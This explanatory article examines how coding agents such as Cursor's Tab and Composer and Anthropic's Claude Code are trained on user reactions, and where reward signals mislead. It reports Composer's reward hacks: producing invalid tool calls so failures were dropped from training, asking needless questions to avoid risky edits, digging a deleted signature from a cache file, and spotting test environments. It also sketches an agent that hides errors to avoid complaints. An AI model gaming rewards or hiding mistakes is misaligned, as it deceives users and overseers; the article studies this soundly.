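# Training AI Agents on User Corrections and the Risk of Hidden Mistakes

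## What user corrections are and how they become training data

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work in steps. It reads and edits files, runs commands, checks the output and chooses the next step. Examples include Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Users respond to an agent's work by accepting or rejecting an edit, rewriting it by hand, stopping the agent partway through, or telling it that it has misread the request. The companies behind these tools store many of those reactions, and some train later versions of the model on them.

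User reactions are appealing as training data because they come from real work, so they can reveal errors that nobody thought to write a test for, such as a report that prints the wrong total. But a reaction also depends on things unrelated to the code, such as how closely the user looked and which buttons the tool offered.

A *correction signal* is a user's recorded reaction to an agent's work that a company uses to judge the quality of that work. The *correction rate* is the share of an agent's tasks or turns in which the user corrects or stops it. A turn is one user message and all the work the agent does in response. The correction rate can fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes, because it attempts less, or because its mistakes are better hidden, so a falling rate isn't necessarily progress. Nearly all the public evidence concerns programming, where users can run the result and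 see whether it works.

### One short session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical session had about four turns, with each prompt setting off around ten actions by the agent. In an invented session of that size, a programmer at a small firm asks why invoices for Japanese customers carry yesterday's date. The agent reads a few files, runs the tests, changes the function that converts times and reports the problem solved, and she approves the edit. She then asks for a test. The agent starts writing one but also begins rewriting a setup file that all the other tests depend on, so she presses Esc and types that the setup file should stay as it was. On the third turn the agent finishes the test, and she renames one variable by hand. On the fourth it commits the work, saving the change to the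 project's history. Two days later a customer in Chicago complains that his invoice carries tomorrow's date. The agent had added Japan's nine hours to every customer's times, so she reverts the commit.

The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The situation is everything the model has in front of it at that step: the request, the files it has opened, the output of the tests. Just before the Esc, the policy may have put 30% on rewriting the setup file and 70% on leaving it alone, and the 30% came up. The *reward* is the number that training assigns to an action or session and teaches the policy to increase. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the model like this:

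$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. The gradient ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. R is the session's reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Training makes every action in the session more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b.

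That formula does not include correctness. The company computes R from whatever evidence it has. Suppose it sets R to 1 for any session that ends in a commit and to 0 for the rest. The invoice session then gets a 1, and training reinforces all its steps, including the nine-hour error. If the reward is already final when the revert happens, the revert does not change it. The time between an action and the moment its reward becomes final is the *feedback window*.

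A longer window includes the revert but doesn't solve *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which earlier actions get the blame or praise for a later reward. The session had about forty actions, and one of them was the mistake. Under the formula above, all forty get equal blame. A common alternative discounts the blame by a constant factor for each step back. If the factor is 0.9 and a penalty of −1 starts from the commit, the fortieth action, the commit gets the full −1 even though nothing was wrong with it. The faulty edit, if it was the tenth action, gets −1 × 0.9³⁰, or about −0.04.

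In *online reinforcement learning*, a company trains a deployed model on the reactions of live users in short, repeated cycles. It releases the model, collects reactions, updates the model, and releases it again. Cursor trains some of its models this way. Short cycles keep the data *on-policy*, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being updated. This matters because rewards give information only about actions that users saw. If last month's model kept rewriting setup files and this month's never does, a thousand presses of Esc to stop those rewrites teach the new model very little. Trainers can reweight old data by how much more likely each action is under the new version than under the old one, but the weights become erratic when the two versions differ much.

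Some systems learn from corrections without training a model. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent of the same name that records its user's edits, plan corrections, and approved and rejected commands, then turns them into written rules about how often to ask for help. These rules are also called a policy, which can be confusing, but they are text, and the model's parameters don't change.

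### The reactions and what they can mean

| Signal | What the log holds | When it arrives | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A "yes" at a prompt, or a suggestion the user kept | Within seconds | The code is right; the user clicked without reading; the user plans to repair it later |
| Rejection | A "no" at a prompt, or a prompt the user closed | Within seconds | The code is wrong; the user changed their mind; the user would rather run the command personally |
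| Edit after acceptance | The difference between the agent's text and the text the user kept | Minutes to days later | The agent made a mistake; the user prefers other names; the task grew |
| Revert | A command that restores an earlier version | Minutes to weeks later | A bug came to light; the user dropped the feature, sound code and all |
| Interruption | A stop key, and the action it cut short | While the agent works | The agent went off course; it was too slow; the user already had enough |
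| Corrective follow-up message | The text of the message | After the turn, or during it | The agent misread the request; the request left something out; the user wants something new |
| Silence | Nothing | Never, so the company must choose a cut-off | The user is satisfied; the user did not look; the user gave up and did it by hand |

The rows overlap in practice. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user can type a correction without interrupting the agent, which receives it when the running tools finish and can change course within the same turn. Pressing Esc stops the agent at once but leaves completed file changes in place, so bad work can remain after an interruption.

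The rate of corrections a company finds depends heavily on which kind it counts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in about 4.5% of turns and pushed back in a message in 45.7%, so counting only interruptions would have missed about nine in ten objections. Language models labelled the data, and the volunteers were early adopters who tended to nitpick, so the 45.7% rate probably doesn't hold for all users.

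Users' acceptance of code is also a flawed training signal. In the same data, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit, rising to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues note that either better-targeted output or laxer scrutiny could explain the difference. Their security scan gives some support to laxer scrutiny but does not settle the matter. Commits from those sessions introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, against 0.15 where human and agent wrote the code together, so a reward for surviving code would have favoured the sessions with more vulnerabilities per line.

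Companies infer all the signals in the table from users' behaviour. With an explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up, the user knowingly judges the work, so the signal is probably less ambiguous, but it comes only from people who bother to click. Companies handle these ratings in different ways. When a user gives Claude a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation. Claude Code's pop-up survey about how the session is going records only the rating, and Anthropic's *Data usage* rules out training on the answers.

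GitHub collects both kinds. Since 24 April 2026, it has used interaction data from individual Copilot accounts for training unless the user opts out. This data includes outputs "accepted or modified by you" and thumbs ratings. GitHub justified the change with an earlier trial on data from Microsoft employees, after which the *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions shown that users accepted, rose in several programming languages. GitHub gave no figure for whether the code was better.

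GitHub does not train on reactions from Copilot Business and Enterprise accounts. Anthropic trains on Claude Code sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts whose owners have left the training setting on, and on commercial customers' sessions only if the customer has chosen to provide them. The reactions therefore come disproportionately from individuals, who may have no colleague reviewing the code before it ships. These policies do not specify whether or how an acceptance or an Esc becomes a reward.

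### How often users step in

The largest public count of interruptions is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. Its authors followed interactive Claude Code sessions from accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and sorted them by how many sessions the user had behind them. They also used Claude to classify transcripts that privacy rules kept them from reading. Two things rose with experience:

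- Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code with full automatic approval, in which no action waits for permission, in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions it was over 40%.
- Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns. More experienced users did so in around 9%.

People interrupt the agent more often as they come to trust it more, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise it. New users approve each action before it happens and stop a bad one by answering "no", which the log records as a rejection. Users on automatic approval have no prompt to answer, so they have to press Esc to object, which counts as an interruption. Part of the rise in interruptions therefore comes from objections that would otherwise have been recorded as rejections.

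Greater use of automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. The interruption rate goes from 5% to 9% of turns while automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions. If these figures are accurate, shares of sessions match shares of turns, and nothing else changed, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% under manual approval. That gap seems too wide. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also watch more shrewdly and take on harder tasks. Experienced users are also a selected group, because reaching 750 sessions between late September and mid-February takes about five sessions a day, and people who disliked the tool had left long before.

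Users' reasons for interrupting are just as mixed. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions into clusters. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, a category that includes both the agent's errors and facts nobody had told it. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5%, the user changed the requirements. A fixed penalty for every press of Esc would penalize the agent equally in all these cases.

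By contrast, human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Here the fall in corrections does look like a sign of better work, but only because there was a separate measure of success, which Claude judged.

### How auto mode changes the record

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that until 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before every file write and shell command. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, describes three levels of checking. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits inside the project also run without one, since the user can review and undo them later through version control. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests,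 goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations of them. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent tries a safer approach. The system alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

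If the invoice session runs under manual approval, the programmer answers a prompt for each edit and each test run, and the log records her decisions. In auto mode, the same model makes the same edits with the same nine-hour error, but the log contains no response from her until she presses Esc in the second turn.

The difference is visible in the event log that organisations can export from Claude Code to their own systems. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the log records the source of each permission decision, with separate codes for a one-time "yes", for "yes, and don't ask again", for "no", and for a prompt that the user closed without answering, which counts as a rejection. Decisions made without a prompt, whether by a saved rule or by the permission mode, all get the code "config". Anthropic does not present this log as training data, but any company that learns from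 approvals must choose which ones to count. Counting every acceptance includes decisions that no person made, while counting only human answers leaves very few, mostly from sessions where the classifier kept objecting. The codes can also be wrong. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged a crashed permission request as the user's "no".

Removing permission prompts may not lose much information. Users approved 97% of them, by Anthropic's count, but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. If a fair coin toss carries one bit of information, an answer to a permission prompt carries at most 0.19 bits, and an answer to a plan carries up to 0.96.

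Many of those approvals were also reflexive. Anthropic had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for its new default, so people protecting their own projects may well refuse more often. Still, the decline within a session makes a late approval weaker evidence than an early one, so a training reward that weights them equally will overrate what agents do late in long sessions.

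The main loss in auto mode is the user's occasional "no" to a permission prompt, which identifies the exact action the user objects to before it runs. In auto mode, the user objects later by pressing Esc, sending a message or reverting a change, with other actions in between, so the company has to work out which action the objection was about. Many users had already turned off some or all of these prompts before August. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

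## How Cursor trains its coding models on acceptances, edits and follow-up messages

Anthropic and GitHub have published which user data they train on, but not how they turn users' reactions into rewards. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has explained part of its method for two products. Cursor Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. Tab's training is much easier to follow, because the programmer reacts to each suggestion within seconds and the reaction applies to that suggestion alone.

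### The reward for Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts what the user will do next whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

A wrong suggestion distracts the person typing. Often no model could make a right one, because the code so far doesn't determine what comes next. For example, someone who has just opened an empty file could be about to write almost anything. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing. *Abstention* means suggesting nothing, asking a question or leaving the work undone, and a reward can encourage or discourage it.

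Jain explains Cursor's reward with a simplified version. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

At p = 40%, the suggestion's average reward is 0.15, which is higher than the 0 for showing nothing. At p = 10%, its average reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better.

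For any other threshold τ, the reward is 1 − τ for an acceptance and −τ for a rejection, so the expected reward is p − τ. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. If the reward is A for an acceptance and −C for a rejection, showing the suggestion has a positive expected reward when p > C/(A + C). Rewards of 3 and −1 also put the threshold at 25%, while 1 and −1 move it to 50%. Because the 25% threshold is a minimum for each suggestion, a policy that follows it will have a somewhat higher average acceptance rate.

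Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Either way, p is the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, not the chance that the code is right. A subtly wrong line has the same p as a correct one if the user can't see the mistake before pressing Tab.

### How an accepted suggestion changes the model

Cursor updates Tab with a *policy gradient* method, the kind of update shown earlier for a whole session. Tab's case is simpler, because each reward belongs to a single action. Without a baseline, the formula is:

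$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

J(θ) is the average reward of a model with parameters θ. The state s is the user's codebase at the time of the request, P is the distribution of these states across users, and the action a is either a suggestion or the choice to show nothing. 𝔼 is an average over many requests. Cursor can estimate this average from its logs because users determine the reward R by accepting suggestions or not. Ordinary machine-learning software computes the gradient.

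A stripped-down case makes the update easier to see. Suppose that in some situation Tab shows one particular suggestion with probability q and otherwise shows nothing, and that a single parameter z controls q through the logistic curve q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it drops out of the average, and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = q(1-q)(p-\tau)$$

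As intended, training makes the model more likely to show a suggestion when p, the probability that a user accepts it, is above the threshold, and less likely when p is below. But the gradient also contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the probability of showing the suggestion, so learning is slow when q is near 0. With p = 40% and a threshold of 25%, the gradient is 0.0375 when q is 50% but only 0.003 when q is 2%. A suggestion that the model has almost stopped showing therefore comes back slowly, even if four in ten users would now accept it, because hardly anyone sees it. Showing nothing is safe for the model, but it produces no evidence that a suggestion would have done better.

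Because the data has to be on-policy, Cursor must release each new version before it can make the next update. Jain said it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect data for the next update. At 400 million requests a day, about 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time, though Jain didn't say what share goes to the newest checkpoint. Jain called this approach unusual for 2025, when most providers trained on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid labellers and released a new model every few months.

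### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For illustration, if users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 75, the new model would show them 79, of which they would accept about 25 and reject about 54. Programmers would get about as much useful help as before, with 28% fewer unwanted suggestions.

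That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't mean that Tab got 28% better at writing code. The wording "28% higher accept rate" fits a relative increase better than one in percentage points. An increase of 28 percentage points would raise the rate in this example to 53% and the number of accepted suggestions by two thirds, which would have made a more impressive headline.

A simpler method comes close to the same result without changing the model that makes the suggestions. It trains a second, smaller model to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion, then hides those unlikely to be accepted. Jain recounts that in 2022 the researcher Parth Thakkar found a filter inside GitHub Copilot that combined eleven features, such as the programming language and the user's reaction to the previous suggestion, into a score. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor's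 best guess is that the score predicted acceptance. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself, so that the decision to show a suggestion could use everything Tab had learned about code.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, tested a filter of this kind on Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Users had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. The filter could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. Out of every 100 suggestions, it would hide about 25, including 1.3 that users had accepted, and the acceptance rate for the rest would be 28.3%.

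Mozannar and colleagues report a rise of 7.2 points, but the correct figure is 5.8 points, a relative increase of 26%, because their formula treats the wrongly hidden suggestions as a share of accepted suggestions when they are a share of all suggestions shown. The filter thus nearly matches Tab's percentages, but it hides about 6% of the useful suggestions, whereas Tab seems to have lost none. The comparison is rough because the products and users differ, and Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter only on old logs, not with users. Still, much of Tab's published gain could have come from learning when to show nothing.

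### Choosing the threshold

Mozannar and colleagues also worked out where the threshold ought to be if the goal is to save the programmer time. A suggestion is worth showing when the chance of acceptance exceeds

$$P^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{time to write the code by hand} - \text{time to edit an accepted suggestion}}$$

If checking takes 3 seconds, writing by hand takes 20, editing takes 8 and the wait is negligible, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. The researchers could not estimate these times from the logs. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, so developers have to set the threshold largely by judgement.

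A reward based on typing speed avoids that judgement but gives odd results. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) rewarded a text autocomplete model for the time it saved, minus the time the user spent looking at suggestions. For a suggestion of L characters, this reward gives a threshold of α + β/L, where α is the time needed to read each character and β is the fixed time needed to glance at the suggestion, both relative to the time needed to write one character. Their initial estimates give a threshold of 10% for a five-letter completion.

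Chitnis and colleagues then measured the delays on nine people. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and an incorrect one by about 50, whatever its length. These delays were so small next to the time saved that the best threshold dropped to zero, meaning the model should always suggest something. In simulations with an idealised user who makes no typos and accepts every correct suggestion, reinforcement learning didn't measurably beat a fixed threshold either. But Chitnis and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people dislike constant suggestions. Cursor's penalty for rejected suggestions accounts for this annoyance, which typing delays mostly don't reflect.

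### What counts as a rejection

Users accept a suggestion with a keypress but usually reject one without pressing anything, so the model's developer has to choose a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf, the team behind an open-source training system, re-created Cursor's method and published the rule it used in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes any other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab press.

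That rule mislabels quite a few situations. The training data records a rejection when a user takes eleven seconds to read a long suggestion before accepting it, when a user stops to answer the phone, and when a user reads the suggestion, finds it right and types it out by hand. Mozannar and colleagues mention the related case of a rejected suggestion that helped anyway.

Random mislabelling mostly slows learning. The ten-second rule does more harm because it mislabels some kinds of suggestion more often than others. Suppose it turns one in five acceptances into rejections. The logged acceptance rate is then 0.8 times the true rate, so a suggestion needs a true rate of 31% to meet the nominal 25% threshold. If the rule turns half of the acceptances of long suggestions into rejections, because they take longer to read, those suggestions need a true rate of 50%. Training would then steer the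 model towards short suggestions for reasons unrelated to their quality.

RLinf has tested this only with a language model in place of real users. This judge scored completions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about twenty times its size. The same judge seems to have supplied the training reward, so the result mainly shows that the training system works.

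Even without mislabelling, rewarding acceptance can favour short suggestions. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of approving each line of a correct-looking five-line block. The chance of approving the whole block is 59%, so its expected reward is 0.34 under Jain's simplified scheme. If the lines are shown one at a time, each has an expected reward of 0.65, for a total of 3.25. The user gets the same code by pressing Tab five times, but the total reward is almost ten times as large. This is presumably one reason Cursor's real reward accounts for size.

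Mozannar and colleagues looked for the effect in practice. They trained a model on Copilot logs to predict acceptance, then had it choose how much of the known solution to show for each of 164 Python problems. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the model chose to stop within the first fifth for more than 60 of the problems, and for at least 40 it chose a single token, which is a word or part of one. When the prompt contained only the problem description, the model did not clearly favor any length. The training logs contained only suggestions that Copilot had chosen to show, which may themselves have been short.

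Whether a user accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing when it appears. In an earlier study by the same group, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each of about 1,100 suggestions appeared. A model given those labels predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy, compared with 62% without them. Cursor's logs presumably don't contain such labels, and Tab partly learns to predict whether the user is paying attention.

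### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's sessions are longer than Tab's single suggestions, and users' reactions are messier. Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulated coding environments, where the model works on a copy of a codebase and automatic checks supply the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes an additional training stage that uses live sessions. Cursor added this stage because users are harder to simulate than computers, and a model playing the user introduces its own errors into training.

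Each cycle goes through the same steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of interaction into rewards.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights to match.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, its internal collection of realistic coding tasks.
4. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users and starts again.

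The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose an agent asks a clarifying question in 5% of its tasks, and users like the questions. Training on those reactions increases the rate. If the trainers keep using the same data after the rate has reached 40%, they are still rewarding questions based on how users reacted when questions were rare.

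In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said the training uses signals that "the user was happy or sad" about a particular output. He called the method inefficient for now because each update needs a large amount of data, and the training hardware sits idle while users supply it.

His fellow guest Dmytro Dzhulgakov, of the infrastructure company Fireworks, explained that in simulation, trainers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If 3 of 16 attempts succeed, the trainers know that the task is hard and can compare the good attempts with the bad ones. A real user makes a request once, so if the result is poor, nobody can tell whether another attempt would have gone better. A bad experiment also wastes only computing time in simulation, but it spoils somebody's work in production.

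Cassano concluded from this that live training can only improve a model that is already good enough to release. People won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback, and Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first. This limits what users' corrections can contribute, at least at present. It also means that any bad habit from live training starts as a small change to a competent model.

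### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the live-trained version of Composer 1.5 on users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. It isn't related to Claude Code's auto mode. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues reported these:

| Measure | Change | What else could move it |
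|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | The agent makes fewer risky edits; users check less carefully |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Errors take longer to surface; users get annoyed less often because they wait less |
| Latency | −10.3% | The agent does less work before it answers |

Cursor gives no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error for these changes, but it has enough traffic to detect changes this small. If one turn in ten led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a fall of 3.13% would take the rate from 10% to 9.69%, and a standard test would need roughly 150,000 turns per version to detect that reliably. A company with fewer users would struggle to detect it.

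*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures that closely resemble the table's first two rows. Cursor uses them to test changes to its harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools. The first, "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. The second is user satisfaction, which a language model judges from the user's reply. Moving on to the next feature counts as satisfaction, and pasting in a stack trace (the error report a program prints when it crashes) counts as dissatisfaction.

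Both measures use what people do after they have had some time with the code, so they are better evidence than a click on "accept". They still depend on the user noticing a problem. The programmer whose agent added nine hours to every invoice approved the edit and asked for a test. Her program never crashed, so she had no stack trace to paste, and she appears satisfied in that session.

The agent chooses which edits to make, so the persistence figure could have another explanation. Suppose that 80 of 100 tasks are routine and 90% of their edits persist, while the other 20 are risky and only half of their edits persist. Overall, 82% of edits persist. If the agent learns to skip between five and six of the risky tasks, that figure rises by about 2.28% in relative terms, even though the agent's code is no better. The A/B table can't rule this out because it has no row for how often each version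 made an edit. The possibility is worth taking seriously because Composer did start to avoid risky edits at one point.

### Broken tool calls

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into tiny functions to score better on a complexity measure. In live training, any step between the user's reaction and the final reward can create an opportunity for reward hacking, and they describe two hacks from Composer's training.

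One problem involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. A call is invalid if, for instance, it names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never reached the training data.

Suppose a success has a reward of 1 and a failure has a reward of −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and a task with an 80% chance has an expected reward of +0.6. A broken call removes the example, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so the model should start breaking calls when its chance of success drops below 50%. The discard rule had accidentally given Composer something like Tab's option to show nothing.

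Cursor describes the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without any plan on the model's part. If q is the probability of a broken call on a given task and p the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, the average update to the parameter that controls q is

$$q(1-q)(1-2p)$$

On tasks with p below 50%, this is positive. Honest attempts keep getting negative rewards, which makes them less likely. Broken calls never get a negative reward, so they become more likely instead. A few accidental broken calls at the start are enough for this to happen.

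Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of −1, the model does better to try the hard task, which has an expected reward of −0.6. A smaller penalty may not be enough. With a penalty of only 0.3, the model would still do better to break the call whenever its chance of succeeding at the task was below 35%.

Discarding the invalid calls was a reasonable choice, because a failed call isn't always the model's fault. Heule and Katz classify tool errors by cause, and some come from an outage at an outside supplier or from a user cancelling. Punishing the model for those would teach it to avoid unreliable tools. Their system also calculates a normal error rate for each combination of tool and model, and alerts engineers when errors climb well above it. Such an alert would probably catch a wave of broken calls, although Jackson and colleagues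 don't explain how Cursor found this hack.

### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since, as Jackson and colleagues put it, it "wouldn't get punished for code it didn't write". Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of what they call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses that contained an edit would have fallen steeply.

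In the simplest version of the reward, an edit the user keeps earns 1, an edit the user rejects earns −1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question is better. An edit with a 90% chance has an expected reward of 0.8, so the agent should make it. The agent does best by asking when the chance is below 50% and editing when it is above, and its editing rate should stabilize.

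Jackson and colleagues don't reveal the quirk that prevented this. A reward would have the same effect if it gave a question the same score as the edit that follows the user's answer. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of getting the edit right without asking, and a 92% chance after the user answers a question. Asking then raises the expected reward from 0.80 to 0.84. The agent would gain from asking however little the answer helped, because the reward ignores the user's effort in answering. If each question reduced the reward by 0.2, the agent would gain from asking only when the answer improved its chances by more than ten percentage points.

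Cursor noticed the drop in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. It did not give the new formula, but the change had to raise the reward for edits or lower it for questions. Too strong a correction would bring back the over-eager editing that Cursor also wants to avoid.

Abstention of this kind greatly lowers the correction rate. Suppose users make 70 routine requests, each of which the agent has a 90% chance of getting right, and 30 risky ones, each with a 40% chance. If the agent attempts everything, users have to correct 7 routine edits and 18 risky ones, a correction rate of 25%. If it responds to every risky request with a question, and users only answer, the rate falls to 7%. The agent is no better at programming and has left its hardest work undone, but someone tracking only corrections would see a large improvement.

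The same kind of reward can lead both Tab and Composer to hold back, but this inconveniences Composer's users much more. When Tab shows nothing, the programmer keeps typing and may not even notice. When an agent is asked to fix a bug and responds with a needless question, the programmer has to read it, answer it and wait. A reward of 0 for doing nothing is reasonable for autocomplete but much too high for an agent.

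### Cursor's case for learning from real users

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit every part of the production system. But they argue that it is also easier to catch. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, while real users complain or leave when their work isn't done. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

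Cursor has seen its models find shortcuts in simulated tasks. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor created tasks by deleting a feature from a working codebase and asking the model to rebuild it, with the original tests as the reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model found a leftover cache file from a type checker and worked out its format to recover a function signature that Cursor had deleted. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library. The tests passed in both cases. In the podcast, Cassano also reported that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks it has learned in such environments.

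The second half of the argument, that users expose the hacks, has less support. Cursor found the Composer 2.5 hacks with automated monitoring tools, and it caught the clarifying questions by watching the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't report any case in which users' complaints revealed a hack. Monitoring can be just as effective as user complaints, but engineers can only set alarms for quantities that someone thought to measure.

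Jackson and colleagues also state a condition on which their argument depends, that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". The reward measures what users do, mostly soon after Composer suggests an edit. They report that Composer gets its feedback within an hour of the suggestion because most interactions are short. A revert two days later would come too late to affect the reward.

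### The hack that would not show up

Both of Composer's reported hacks left obvious traces in data Cursor already had. Invalid tool calls appear as errors in a log, and asking a question when the user expected an edit leaves the edit missing. A hack that made errors harder to notice would leave no such trace and would improve the measures Cursor uses to judge success.

Suppose the invoice program meets a customer whose time zone is missing. The agent can write code that stops with an error or code that silently assumes Tokyo time. If the program stops, the user will probably see the crash within the hour and paste the stack trace into the chat, where Cursor's language model will classify the reply as dissatisfied. If it assumes Tokyo time, the invoices go out with wrong dates, but the user moves on to the next feature and the code stays in place. Suppose the chance of a complaint before the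 reward is final is 30% for the code that stops and 5% for the code that assumes Tokyo time. If the reward is 1 for no complaint and −1 for a complaint, the expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.9. Training would therefore favour the code that assumes Tokyo time, raising the Keep Rate and reducing dissatisfied follow-ups. Unlike the clarifying questions, this change would not affect the editing rate.

There is no public evidence that Composer has learned to do this. Cursor has some protection against it, since every checkpoint has to pass tests that don't depend on users' opinions. Those tests would catch a general decline in code quality, but they are less likely to catch a habit that appears only in situations they don't cover, such as missing data in a billing system.

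Both known hacks are easy to see in the logs, and one would expect to find about the same thing whether or not there are others that the logs don't show. Users can report a bug only if they notice it, so the reported cases are good evidence that Cursor checks its data but weak evidence that live users prevent a model from learning hacks.

Longer tasks may help somewhat. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and return with a finished result, which would give users fewer but clearer occasions to judge it. Cassano expects to lengthen the training cycle for the same reason, after shortening it for a time to keep training stable. A longer cycle gives errors more time to surface, but it also makes it harder to work out which step caused the result. Cursor has begun to address this in Composer 2.5 by attaching written feedback to the step that went wrong.

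### What GitHub and Anthropic disclose

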